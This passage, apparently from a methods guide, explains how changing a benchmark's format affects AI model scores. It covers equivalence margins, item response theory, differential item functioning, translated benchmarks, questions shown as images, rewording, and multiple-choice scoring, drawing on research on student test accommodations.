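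NAEP's researchers made a similar check when they began to allow accommodations. As the Council reported in 2002, they compared the average science scores of various groups in a sample with accommodations allowed and one without them, and found five differences. They then split a sample without accommodations into two random halves and found nine differences between the halves, so allowing accommodations had apparently changed the averages no more than chance would.

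### Showing that two formats are equivalent

Two formats may differ in difficulty even if an experiment finds no significant difference. Suppose a model takes a 50-question test in both formats and solves six questions only in the new format and four only in the old. Its score is 4 points higher in the new format, with a 95 percent interval from −8 to 16. The difference isn't significant, but the new format could be as much as 16 points easier.

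Small studies of students have the same problem. In another Wisconsin experiment, 69 eighth-graders took a mathematics test with and without extra time, and students with and without disabilities did not differ significantly in how much the extra time helped them. With only about 23 students in each of three groups, the study could easily have missed an important difference.

To show that two formats are equivalent, an evaluator first has to decide how large a difference in scores would be acceptable. This equivalence margin should depend on the claim the scores are meant to support. If the claim is that a model clears a bar of 70 percent and it scores about 76, a format effect of 6 points could change the verdict, so the margin has to be smaller, perhaps 3 points. If the claim is that one model beats another, the margin should apply to how much more the new format raises one model's score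 than the other's, and it has to be smaller than the gap between their scores.

The margin, like the claim, should be written down before any results arrive. The usual rule is to call the formats equivalent only if the whole 90 percent interval for the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as running two tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out a gain larger than the margin and one to rule out a loss larger than the margin. In the example with 200 questions, the 90 percent interval is 2.6 to 13.4 points, which extends far beyond a margin of 3 points.

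Showing that two formats are equivalent within a narrow margin takes many questions. Suppose the formats are equally hard but, as in the example, give different results on 22 percent of questions. An evaluator would need about 2,100 questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 3 points from a single run of each format. With the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the narrowest margin that gives the same chance is about 10 points. Reruns would help somewhat, but on a benchmark of that size an evaluator will often have to report the interval and say that equivalence remains unproven.

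### How the choice of scale affects an interaction

Whether one model gains more than another can depend on the units. Suppose a new format raises model A's score from 50 to 60 percent and model B's from 90 to 94 percent. A gains more in percentage points, but B gains more in log-odds, defined as the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion correct. B also removes a larger share of its errors.

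| Model | Old format | New format | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 20% |
| B | 90% | 94% | 4 | 0.55 | 40% |

If the format was meant to help A, this is a differential boost in percentage points but the opposite in log-odds. Neither scale is correct for every purpose. Percentage points suit a claim about how many tasks a model will complete. Log-odds are common in statistical models of ability, partly because they account for how little room a model at 90 percent has to improve. The evaluator should choose both the scale and the margin before seeing the results.

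The strict interaction hypothesis has the advantage that if A improves and B does not, this is true on all three scales. If both improve, the evaluator should check whether the same model gains more on all three scales, and be wary of the result if not.

Comparing test takers who start from similar scores also helps. Weston describes an earlier read-aloud experiment by Tindal and colleagues (1997) in which all students gained on a mathematics test. When the researchers limited the general-education group to its lowest-ranked students, that group no longer showed a gain, and an interaction between format and student group appeared. An evaluator can similarly compare models that had similar scores in the old format but differ in the access skill. If two models start at the same score, the one that gains more in points also gains more in log-odds.

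## Checking whether individual questions behave the same way

A model can get the same score in two formats even though some questions have become easier and others harder. For example, turning a science test into pictures might make 20 questions about diagrams easier and 20 questions with long formulas harder. If the two effects cancel out, the average score stays the same, but models that read diagrams well gain an advantage.

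Two models can also get similar total scores by answering different questions correctly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants of Mistral 7B that got 109 and 113 of 250 questions right on a task about humorous edits to names. The first did about 30 points better when the correct answer was option A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C. A new format that put more of the correct answers at A might reverse their ranking.

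NAEP's researchers found no clear effect of accommodations on average science scores, but those averages covered whole groups of students, most of whom used no accommodation. The researchers also looked at individual questions. According to the National Research Council's *Effects of Accommodations on Test Performance* (2002), 37 percent of the fourth-grade science questions and 28 percent of the twelfth-grade ones seemed harder for students with accommodations than for equally able students without them. The same check comparing Black and white students flagged only 10 and 12 percent.

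### Ability and difficulty on one scale

To compare questions fairly, an evaluator has to separate how hard a question is from how able the test takers are. Item response theory (IRT) does this with a statistical model of each answer. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the test taker's ability *θ* minus the question's difficulty *b*:

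*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

The chance of a correct answer is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, 73 percent when ability is one unit higher, and 88 percent when it is two units higher. The units are called logits because ability minus difficulty, *θ* − *b*, is the log-odds of success. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who answered which questions correctly.

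The scale for ability and difficulty has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged (Land and Bikel, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*). An evaluator who estimates difficulties separately in two formats therefore can't simply subtract one set from the other.

### Differential item functioning

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder in one group or format than in another for test-takers of equal overall ability. Two groups can therefore differ in average score without any question showing DIF. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested for DIF on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but no request was detectably harder for either group when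 models of similar refusal ability were compared.

Anchor questions, which the evaluator assumes behave the same way in both formats, make two separately estimated scales comparable. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.3 logits in the old format and 0.2 in the new one, and another question goes from 0.1 to 1.8. That question's difficulty rose by 1.7 logits, but the anchors' average rose by 0.5, so the shift particular to that question is 1.2 logits. Anchors can also help convert scores between formats.

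Subtracting the anchors' shift also removes any effect the new format has on all questions equally. If pictures made every question 0.5 logits harder, no question would show DIF, so the test for DIF can't replace the experiment on average scores.

The Mantel-Haenszel test, which Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to this problem, needs neither IRT nor a separate set of anchors. It matches test takers on a score instead. Suppose 120 students take a test on paper and 120 others take it on a tablet, with these results on one question:

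| Overall score | Right on paper | Right on tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Middle | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| High | 34 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

1. Sort the students into bands by overall score, so that each comparison is between students of similar ability.
2. In each band, multiply the number right on paper by the number wrong on the tablet. Then multiply the number wrong on paper by the number right on the tablet.
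3. Divide each product by the number of students in the band, and add up the two kinds of product across bands.
4. Divide the first sum by the second. A result of 1 means no DIF.

Each band here has 80 students, so the division in step 3 cancels out:

(12×34 + 24×24 + 34×12) / (28×6 + 16×16 + 6×28) = 1,392 / 592 ≈ 2.35

At similar overall scores, the odds of getting this question right are 2.35 times as high on paper, a difference of about 0.85 logits. The usual significance test gives *p* ≈ 0.006. The evaluator repeats this analysis for every question and sets a stricter cutoff to allow for the number of tests.

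The result depends on the score used to match models. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three ability bands and found DIF on 13 of HarmBench's 398 usable requests. When they matched models separately for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one request still showed DIF. The overall score had apparently mixed different tendencies, so models matched on it were not alike. However, the narrower scores may also have hidden real differences between the developers, because they were calculated from the same requests being tested.

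### Three levels of measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that a test relates to its construct in the same way across groups or conditions. Researchers often test for it with a simple equation for each question:

score on the question = intercept + loading × skill + noise

A question's loading is how strongly it reflects the skill, and its intercept sets the score expected at a given level of skill. Each level of invariance requires more to match than the one before and permits more comparisons.

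| Level | What must match in both formats | What an evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | Which questions reflect which skills | The set of skills tested, but no scores |
| Same loadings | Also how strongly each question reflects its skill | Differences within each format, such as how much training improved a model |
| Same intercepts | Also the score expected at each level of skill | Average scores across formats |

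In IRT, difficulty corresponds to the intercept, and discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates stronger test takers from weaker ones, corresponds to the loading. The one-parameter model assumes all questions have the same discrimination, while two-parameter models estimate it for each question. A question that is harder in one format for test takers of equal ability violates the third level of invariance, so an evaluator shouldn't compare averages without checking how much such questions affect them.

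### Translated benchmarks

Translation is the format change for which researchers have run these checks on AI models most thoroughly. In November 2026, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks translated from English:

- MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, which they used in English, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.
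- Global MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They used 400 of them in English, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili.

Dhar and colleagues used the one-parameter model to estimate each question's difficulty separately in each language. They chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. On MGSM, that gave 63 anchors and left 187 questions to test against English.

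| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Mean size of the difficulty shift | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

A shift of 1.14 logits is large. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a question in English and the translation is 1.14 logits harder, the chance falls to 1 / (1 + *e*^1.14) ≈ 24 percent. A model that starts at 90 percent would drop to 74 percent. If the translation is easier by the same amount, the 50 percent chance rises to 76 percent.

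The mean shifts probably overstate the effect of translation because they ignore direction, so random errors in the estimates add to them instead of cancelling out. Global MMLU has a larger mean shift than MGSM but fewer questions with significant DIF, which suggests that its difficulty estimates were less precise. In Global MMLU, 69 percent of questions have significant DIF in Swahili, compared with an average of 24 percent in the other five languages, so Swahili raises the overall average considerably.

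Discrimination varied across languages even more than difficulty did. Dhar and colleagues measured agreement between languages on a scale where 1 means the questions rank identically in every language and 0 is about what chance would give. In the two-parameter model for MGSM, difficulty scored 0.53 and discrimination 0.19. Noise doesn't seem to be the main reason, because discrimination estimates from two random halves of the models correlated fairly well within a language, at 0.61 on average. The low agreement on discrimination puts even the second level of invariance in doubt. It also means that some of the reported difficulty shifts may be changes in discrimination, which the one-parameter model can't represent.

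### Poor translation or weaker language skill

A translated question may be harder because the translation is wrong, or because the models are worse at the language. If the language made every question harder by the same amount, the anchors would adjust for the difference. But a correctly translated question can still show differential item functioning (DIF) if it has a rare word or complicated grammar that requires more language skill than the other questions do.

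Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found clear translation errors in MGSM, although people had translated it. In one German problem, an orange that costs "5 less" than a watermelon became one that costs "5 times less". Another German problem asks how many girls are in the scouts, but the English version asks how many are not. The expected answers still matched the English, so a model that read the German correctly would be marked wrong on these questions.

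They also found a third explanation, faulty scoring. The scoring software misread French numbers, which use commas and full stops differently from English, and it didn't recognise Bengali numerals. Better software alone raised the Bengali score of Google's Gemma3-27B from 45.2 to 86.4 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6 percent in English and 80.0 percent in French. Better scoring raised the French score to 90.0, and correcting the questions raised it to 98.4, while the English score rose to 99.6. The smaller Gemma3-12B scored 13 points lower in Swahili than in English before both corrections and 12 points lower after them, so weaker language skill is the more likely explanation for that gap.

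However, the correction process may have made the gap look smaller than it is. When most strong models failed a translated question, Peter and colleagues had another model retranslate it. If the new version still wasn't solvable, they tried again or reworded the original. These steps could remove correct translations that were difficult for models in that language. This problem doesn't affect the gains from better scoring.

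Several kinds of evidence would help tell poor translation from weaker language skill:

- **Fluent readers.** If people who know the language well also miss the expected answer, or say that the meaning has changed, the translation is probably at fault.
- **A new translation.** A translator who doesn't know how the models did should correct the question, and the same models should then try it again. If the shift disappears, the old translation caused it.
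- **Stronger models.** If language skill is the problem, models that are better at the language should do better on the question. If stronger models more often miss the expected answer, the translation or the answer key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel used this pattern to find wrong answer keys, and 95 percent of their top 200 suspects were indeed wrong.
- **A separate test of the language.** If models with poor Telugu fail the question and those with good Telugu solve it, the translation is probably sound.

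Other studies suggest that the importance of translation errors varies by benchmark. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found that these errors were associated with lower accuracy, even after controlling for faults in the English version and whether a model had solved it. But when *Recovered in Translation* (2026) retranslated MMLU into seven languages, scores rose by only 0.94 percent on average.

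A label such as "human-translated" does not guarantee quality. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), Hindi speakers compared three versions of 50 questions without knowing where each came from. They preferred a new machine translation to the supposedly human one.

### Comparing models with people

In the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that scores of people and models can't be compared as measures of the same trait without measurement invariance. They gave GPT-4 a personality test 100 times. One item, meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks whether the test taker is inventive. Its loading was 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explains 36 percent of the variation for people and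 about 6 percent for GPT-4.

This is good evidence against reading GPT-4's answers as a human personality profile, though treating 100 runs of one model as a population is debatable. It is less relevant to ability tests. Personality items have no right answer, so a score means little unless the answers reflect the trait. On a mathematics test, an answer is correct whatever process produced it. Saying that a model solved 80 percent of the problems and students solved 60 percent is therefore a fair comparison even without invariance, as long as both worked under suitable conditions.

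Invariance is necessary when someone draws conclusions that go beyond those problems. A person's exam score may predict job performance because people who can answer the exam's questions usually have other skills too. A model may reach the same score by remembering facts and lack those other skills. Claims such as "this model has the mathematical ability of an average 14-year-old" therefore require invariance. To support such a claim, an evaluator could match people and models on overall score and look for DIF, then check whether equal scores predict equal success on other mathematical tasks. *PATCH Psychometrics AssisTed benChmarking of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using psychometric methods in such comparisons, with eighth-grade mathematics as its case study.

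Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on law could raise its average score without making it more intelligent in general. They accept that a leaderboard can still rank models on a fixed set of questions.

### Why the results are less certain for AI models

Related models are not independent, so the usual standard errors make DIF look more certain than it is. Land and Bikel dealt with this by excluding models whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's. An evaluator can also repeat the analysis, leaving out one model family at a time, to see which questions still show DIF.

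Contamination can also produce DIF. If models saw a benchmark's English questions in training, those questions will look harder in every other language, even when the translation is perfect. Uneven contamination would show up as DIF, but contamination that affected all the questions equally, including the anchors, would go unnoticed. Newly written questions avoid contamination. Wrong answer keys can also help detect it, because a model is unlikely to agree with them unless it has seen them. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to rate other models' answers agreed with suspected wrong keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. They couldn't tell whether the cause was contamination or too much tuning towards that kind of benchmark.

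The anchors' difficulty may also change. If the new format made the anchors 0.5 logits harder and didn't affect the other questions, the others would seem 0.5 logits easier. Dhar and colleagues chose anchors whose rankings were stable in the same data, but stable rankings don't show that difficulty stayed the same. One remedy is to remove questions that show DIF from the anchors or matching score and run the test again. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that this helps when most questions shift in one direction but can hurt when the shifts are balanced. She recommends it when nobody knows which pattern to expect.

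If the same models took both formats, the evaluator can instead fix each model's ability at its estimate from the old format and re-estimate each question's difficulty from the new answers. This gives each question's total shift in difficulty, and anchors are needed only to work out how much of that shift is common to all questions.

### What to do with flagged questions

Briggs explains in *Differential Item Functioning* that DIF doesn't prove a question is unfair. At a 5 percent significance level, about 9 of 187 questions would be flagged by chance even if none had changed. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the US testing organisation ACT, supports reviewing questions with slight to moderate DIF and keeping them if the review finds no cause of bias.

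The evaluator should look for a cause in the question, the answer key and the scoring, and ask whether that cause involves a target skill or an access skill. The evaluator can fix a mistranslation or a misread number, and should then run the models on the question again. If the new format makes a question harder by demanding more of a target skill, the question is measuring what it is meant to measure and should stay. If the format demands more of an access skill, the evaluator can rewrite the question or replace it with another on the same topic.

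Dropping questions should be a last resort because it can change what the test measures. On Global MMLU, 45.1 percent of the tested science, technology and mathematics questions showed DIF, compared with 23.5 percent in the humanities. Removing all the questions that showed DIF would tilt the benchmark towards the humanities. On a mathematics test, doing so might remove most of the problems with complicated wording, and the score would then measure a narrower skill.

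Dropping flagged questions also makes scores less precise. Dropping 48.3 percent of MGSM's 187 tested questions would leave about 160 of the original 250 and increase the standard error by about a quarter. An evaluator who drops questions has to remove them from both formats and recalculate the old scores. Before doing so, the evaluator can calculate the results with and without the flagged questions. If both sets of results support the same claim, there may be no need to drop any.

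## Changing how questions are presented and answered

The dispute over reading a reading test aloud is about whether the test is meant to measure decoding. Sireci (2004), in *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests*, argues that reading it aloud probably makes it a listening test. He reasons that if reading and listening comprehension are different skills and don't correlate perfectly, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

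Sireci reviews three experiments in which reading tests were read aloud to students, and their results conflict. McKevitt and Elliott played a recording of a reading test to 79 eighth-graders, and neither students with disabilities nor the others gained significantly. Meloy, Deville and Frisbie read four tests aloud to middle-school students, including one in reading comprehension. Students with a reading disability gained about 0.75 standard deviations and the others about 0.50, a difference that could be due to chance. Kosciolek and Ysseldyke found gains of 0.56 for students with disabilities and 0.10 for the others. This looks like the larger benefit for students with disabilities that supporters of reading aloud hope for, but the study had only 31 students. Sireci concludes that schools may sometimes have good reason to read the test aloud but should not pool those scores with the rest.

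*A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014), a later review, covers 19 studies. When tests were read aloud, students with disabilities gained an average of 0.56 standard deviations in reading and 0.13 in mathematics. The larger gain in reading fits either view of decoding. Sireci also mentions a study in which the same two-factor structure fitted read-aloud and standard scores. This is evidence for the weakest level of measurement invariance, which isn't enough to justify comparing averages.

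A test can help students who struggle with decoding and still measure that skill. *Enhancing Accessibility for Students with Decoding Difficulties on Large-Scale Reading Assessments* describes a study of 207 fourth-graders that compared three versions of a test: one with everything read aloud, one with only the questions and answer options read aloud, and one with those plus proper nouns read aloud. All three made a significant difference for students with decoding difficulties. When only the questions and answer options are read aloud, students still have to decode the passage. Shanahan on Literacy's *Accommodating Reading Comprehension with Listening* opposes replacing reading with listening on such tests but favors the idea of letting students read the passage aloud themselves.

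If an evaluator supplies typed text on a benchmark for reading scanned documents, the benchmark no longer tests whether the model can read scans, just as a teacher who reads a passage aloud can't tell whether students could have read it themselves.

### From paper to computer

In 2015 and 2016, Massachusetts let school districts choose between paper and online versions of the same exam, PARCC. About half chose each. *Is the Pen Mightier Than the Keyboard?* (Backes and Cowan, 2018) uses this split to measure the effect of testing online. *Is the pen mightier than the mouse?* (NCM, 2018), a summary from Sweden's national centre for mathematics education, reports that in grades 3 to 8, students who took the exam online scored about 0.10 standard deviations lower in mathematics and 0.25 lower in English than those who took it on paper.

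The English gap was equivalent to nearly a full year of learning, according to Education Week (2019), and it was wider for weaker students, special education students and English learners. Districts volunteered to go online rather than being assigned at random, and Education Week (2018) reports that the volunteers were mostly high-performing. That should have raised the online scores, so it can't easily explain why they were lower.

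In the second year of online testing, the gap between online and paper scores shrank by a third in mathematics and by half in English. When the state moved to a different test, Backes and Cowan found no difference between the two formats, according to IES, the research arm of the US education department. The online penalty therefore seems to have come from one particular test and from students being new to it, so a correction calculated in 2015 would soon have been wrong.

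PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, switched most countries to computers in 2015. The OECD, which runs PISA, first held a field trial that randomly assigned pupils to paper or computer, according to FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison?* (2018). *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results*, by the Australian campaign group Save Our Schools, reports that pupils on computers scored 22 points lower than those on paper in Germany, 15 in Ireland and 11 in Sweden. Adding the three-country average of 16 points to every computer score would leave Germany 6 points too low and Sweden 5 too high. The OECD used the trial to check whether each question worked the same way on paper and on screen.

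AI models don't get used to a format between runs, but developers may train the next version on many more images. If a correction for using pictures is measured on this year's models, it could therefore go out of date as quickly as the PARCC correction did.

### Text shown as an image

The studies of text shown as pictures disagree about why models lose points, and their controls help explain the disagreement.

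VISTA-Bench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 1,500 questions, 500 of which test knowledge and have no accompanying picture. Showing questions of this type as images instead of text lowered scores by an average of 15.2 points across 18 models. The average drop was 10.5 points on questions that already came with a photo or diagram. Results varied widely by model. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 points, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview lost 1.6, and the small model NEO-9B-SFT lost 31.

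Clean rendering nearly closed the gap for one model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, whose overall loss was only 3.1 points. Tiny print raised its loss to 7.7 points and a handwriting-style font raised it to 9.2. Two other models still did worse on images at their best font size, so a larger font doesn't solve the problem for every model.

Liu and colleagues also ran the images through separate text-recognition software and gave the models its output. With good software, Qwen3-VL-8B's loss fell from 6.8 points to 3.1, so misreading accounts for part of the gap. With Tesseract, an older program, the loss grew to 25.9 points. An evaluator who used Tesseract as the control would have attributed the program's errors to the model.

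Sun and colleagues found a much larger loss, little of it caused by difficulty reading the images. On GSM8K's word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6 percent from text and 30.7 percent from images. When it transcribed each image in one run and solved the transcribed problem in another, it scored 94.8 percent. Across the study, its average reply shrank from 618 characters with text to 32 with images because it gave an answer without working through the problem. Across all the models, calculation mistakes rose from 11.1 percent of errors with text to 16.7 percent with images, while the shares for faulty knowledge and faulty reasoning hardly changed.

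Lau and colleagues tested the same model on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. Its replies were about as long from images (985 tokens on average) as from text (949), but it scored 4.7 points lower from images. The prompt may explain much of the contrast with the 63-point loss on GSM8K. Lau and colleagues told every model to reason step by step, and Sun and colleagues recommend adding such an instruction when the input is an image. If the prompt is the explanation, most of the GSM8K loss was a failure to elicit the model's ability, which adding one sentence to the prompt could fix. But when Liu and colleagues tried a step-by-step prompt, it helped another model substantially on some benchmarks and changed little for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the explanation needs a direct test.

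Lau and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 92 percent of the problems it got wrong when shown them as images. This is weaker evidence than the extracted-text scores. The model transcribed 97 percent of all the problems correctly, so a high figure was almost certain. It also failed about 122 of the 500 problems when given them as text, compared with 144 as images.

Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, made a different change. They replaced words in 1,516 MMLU questions with pictures of the things the words refer to, so that a picture of playing cards might stand for "cards". The average loss across 42 models was 19.6 points. For nine of the models they ran two controls:

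- They kept the full text and added blank images of the same size. Scores stayed within one point of the text-only scores, so longer input was not the problem.
- They replaced each word with a picture of the word itself. Seven of the nine models lost between 0.4 and 7 points. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 92.5 percent from text, 90.6 from pictures of words and 76.1 from pictures of things.

Most of the loss for those seven models therefore came from working out what the pictures showed. Some of it may have been because the pictures were unclear. Two people who had to pick each picture's meaning from four options were right 92 and 89 percent of the time. Questions had an average of 4.6 pictures, so someone who was right about each picture 90 percent of the time would identify all the pictures in a question about 62 percent of the time. The surrounding sentence helps, and Hua and colleagues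 removed questions that another model couldn't answer from captions of the pictures. Still, replacing words with pictures preserves a question less exactly than showing the same words in an image.

### Finding where the points are lost

An evaluator can run these controls in sequence on any benchmark that moves from text to images. The model should get the same instructions at every step, including any request to show its work.

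1. **Original text.** The model answers the questions as typed.
2. **Extracted text.** The model transcribes the image, and then answers from its own transcription in a fresh run.
3. **Clean image.** The model answers directly from the image, in large, plain print.
4. **Realistic image.** The model answers from the kind of image that users send, such as a scan or a phone photo.

Evaluators should have the model transcribe each question in one run and solve it in another. InternVL3-8B scored 87.9 percent on GSM8K with two runs, but zero when Sun and colleagues asked it to do both in one. Evaluators should also check that transcriptions keep the layout. Several models scored zero on a Python benchmark after transcription, probably because transcription removed the indentation that Python depends on.

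If the transcriptions come from the clean images, the total loss splits into three parts:

text − realistic = (text − extracted) + (extracted − clean) + (clean − realistic)

The first part is the loss from reading, the second is the loss from working directly with a picture, and the third comes from poor image quality. Lau and colleagues use the first two parts. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MATH-500 show how the split helps:

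| Image layout | Text | Extracted text | Image | Lost in reading | Lost after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Square | 50.9 | 47.9 | 35.1 | 2.9 | 12.9 |

The model lost about 5 more points when the problems were forced into a square image, all of them in reading. The 13 points it lost after reading stayed the same, so a better layout would not recover them.

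What the evaluator should do about a loss depends on whether handling images is an access skill or a target skill for the claim:

| Pattern | Likely cause | If handling images is an access skill | If it is a target skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text scores below original text | Misread words or lost layout | Make the images clearer and rerun | Count the loss |
| Extracted text matches, clean image scores lower | The model reads the question but works less well from a picture | Ask for step-by-step work, and go back to text if the loss remains | Count the loss under the product's own prompt |
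| Clean image matches, realistic image scores lower | Small print, handwriting or clutter | Use clean images | Count the loss on images like those users send |
| All four match | The image adds little difficulty | Check individual questions, then consider calling the change an accommodation | Check that the images are hard enough to test the skill |
| An image scores above original text | A fault in the text version, or a format the model knows better | Repair the text version | Report the image score |

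A model can score higher from realistic page images than from text. On questions about scientific papers, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 51.9 percent from text and 77.3 percent from images of the pages. They suggest that models have seen many such pages in training. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the same model fell from 97.5 percent with text to 71.7 percent with images. An evaluator therefore can't predict from one benchmark whether switching to images will raise or lower scores on another.

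Scores on the extracted text can also reveal a bad baseline. Pixtral-12B scored 3.8 percent on GSM8K when given the original text and 55.1 percent when given its own transcriptions. A transcription contains nothing useful that the original lacks, so the first score must have understated the model's ability. Subtracting other scores from that baseline would be meaningless until someone fixed the prompt.

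For spoken questions, the evaluator can use a clear recording as step 3 and a noisy one, with the accents of real users, as step 4. Spoken math can be ambiguous, since "x plus one over two" could mean *x* + ½ or (*x* + 1)/2. The evaluator should check that people can write such a question down correctly from the recording before attributing a wrong answer to the model. A voice assistant may also give short replies to keep a conversation moving, which could shorten its reasoning much as images did on GSM8K. The evaluator could use the extracted-text step to distinguish errors caused by shortened reasoning from those caused by mishearing.

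### Rewording the questions

Rewording a question can change whether a model gets it right, even when the question stays in typed text. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the questions of six benchmarks, kept the versions that other models judged equivalent, and gave every version to about twenty models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a typical model got 55 percent of the questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. The share was 37 percent on MMLU and 20 to 24 percent on two mathematics benchmarks and one of tool use.

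Faghih and colleagues also sampled several answers to each wording to account for ordinary variation between runs. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, two answers disagreed 6.6 percent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 percent of the time when it changed.

Faulty rewordings may account for part of the remainder. Human reviewers agreed with the equivalence checks on 97 to 98 percent of the pairs they reviewed. If the other 2 to 3 percent were rewordings that changed the meaning, 15 to 22 percent of questions with eight rewordings would have at least one faulty version. Not every faulty version changes a model's result, but an evaluator should have a person read the wordings on which strong models fail.

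Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility, *A*, as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. If someone tries *k* wordings at random, the chance that the model answers at least one correctly is 1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*, and the chance that it answers all of them correctly is *A*^*k*. Suppose model X answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while model Y answers every question correctly in half its wordings. Both average 50 percent. With five random wordings per question, X gets at least one right on 50 percent of questions and all five right on the same 50 percent. Y gets at least one right on about 97 percent and all five right on about 3 percent.

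Real models differ less starkly, but their order often changes. Of 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points of each other, about half swapped places depending on whether a model had to succeed once in five or all five times. The overall ranking hardly changed when Faghih and colleagues averaged over wordings, with a Kendall's tau between 0.90 and 0.99.

For a leaderboard, then, differences in wording are mostly noise to average out. Asking half the questions in two wordings takes as many prompts as asking all of them in one, and on five of the six benchmarks it gave an average about as precise as the usual score. To support a claim that no user could get a model to do something dangerous, an evaluator needs to know how often at least one wording gets the model to do it. For a product whose mistakes go unnoticed, the evaluator needs to know how often the model succeeds with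 every wording, so sensitivity to wording is part of what they want to measure.

### Multiple choice and written answers

A model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing. If it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among *m* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. With four options, Gemma4-31B's score of 76.1 percent on GPQA Diamond corresponds to knowing about 68 percent of the answers, and its score of 66.0 percent when the questions are presented as pictures corresponds to about 55 percent. The 10-point drop in score is therefore a drop of 13 or 14 points in the share of answers known. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, so it is only approximate when a model can rule out some options.

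No formula can correct for answer options that change the task. One MATH-500 problem asks for the *x* that satisfies 3^(2*x*) + 19 = 10^*x*. Given the options 1, 2, 3 and 4, a model can try each and find that 2 works, since 81 + 19 = 100. The options are appropriate if the test is meant to measure whether a model can recognise a correct solution, but if it is meant to measure equation solving, they let the model skip part of that task.

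Asking for written answers removes the options but adds new access skills. Sireci lists familiarity with a question format among the irrelevant influences on reading scores, and how people enter their answers can also matter. In *PISA Reading*, Zehner, Kroehne and colleagues found that students put more information into their written answers on computer than on paper, and that the difference varied by question. For an AI model, the usual obstacles are the required output format and the grader. In Sun and colleagues' study, format errors made up 5.9 percent of mistakes on text and 8.0 percent on images.

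Multiple choice has scoring problems too. Hua and colleagues' standard scoring looked for the first and last option letters in a reply and accepted either one. This helps a model that adds a stray explanation, but a reply that names two options gets two chances. A new answer format usually brings a new scoring rule, so the evaluator has to separate their effects. One way is to run the same questions under four conditions:

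- **Options only, without the question.** A score well above chance means that the options give away some answers.
- **Question and options.** This is the ordinary multiple-choice score.
- **Question only, with a written answer.** A grader who doesn't know which model wrote the answer compares it with the key.
- **The written answer matched to an option.** A separate program picks the option closest to what the model wrote, without seeing the question or the key.

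If the last two scores agree, the grader is probably sound, and a gap between multiple choice and written answers comes from the help that the options give. If matching raises the score a lot, the grader may be rejecting correct answers that use unexpected words, or the matching program may be assigning nearly correct answers to the correct option. Someone should read a sample of the answers to find out which. Questions such as "Which of the following is not a mammal?" make no sense without their options, so the evaluator should leave them out of all four conditions.

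Which format to keep then depends on how the score will be used. A model that sorts insurance claims into four fixed categories is always given the options, so its multiple-choice score is the relevant one. Patients who describe symptoms to a medical chatbot don't supply a list of possible diagnoses, so the points the chatbot loses when the options are removed should count against it.

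## Changing time limits, token budgets and attempts

Extra time is one of the most common accommodations for students, and the closest equivalent for an AI model is a larger token budget. Whether scores stay comparable after either change depends first on whether the test is meant to measure speed.

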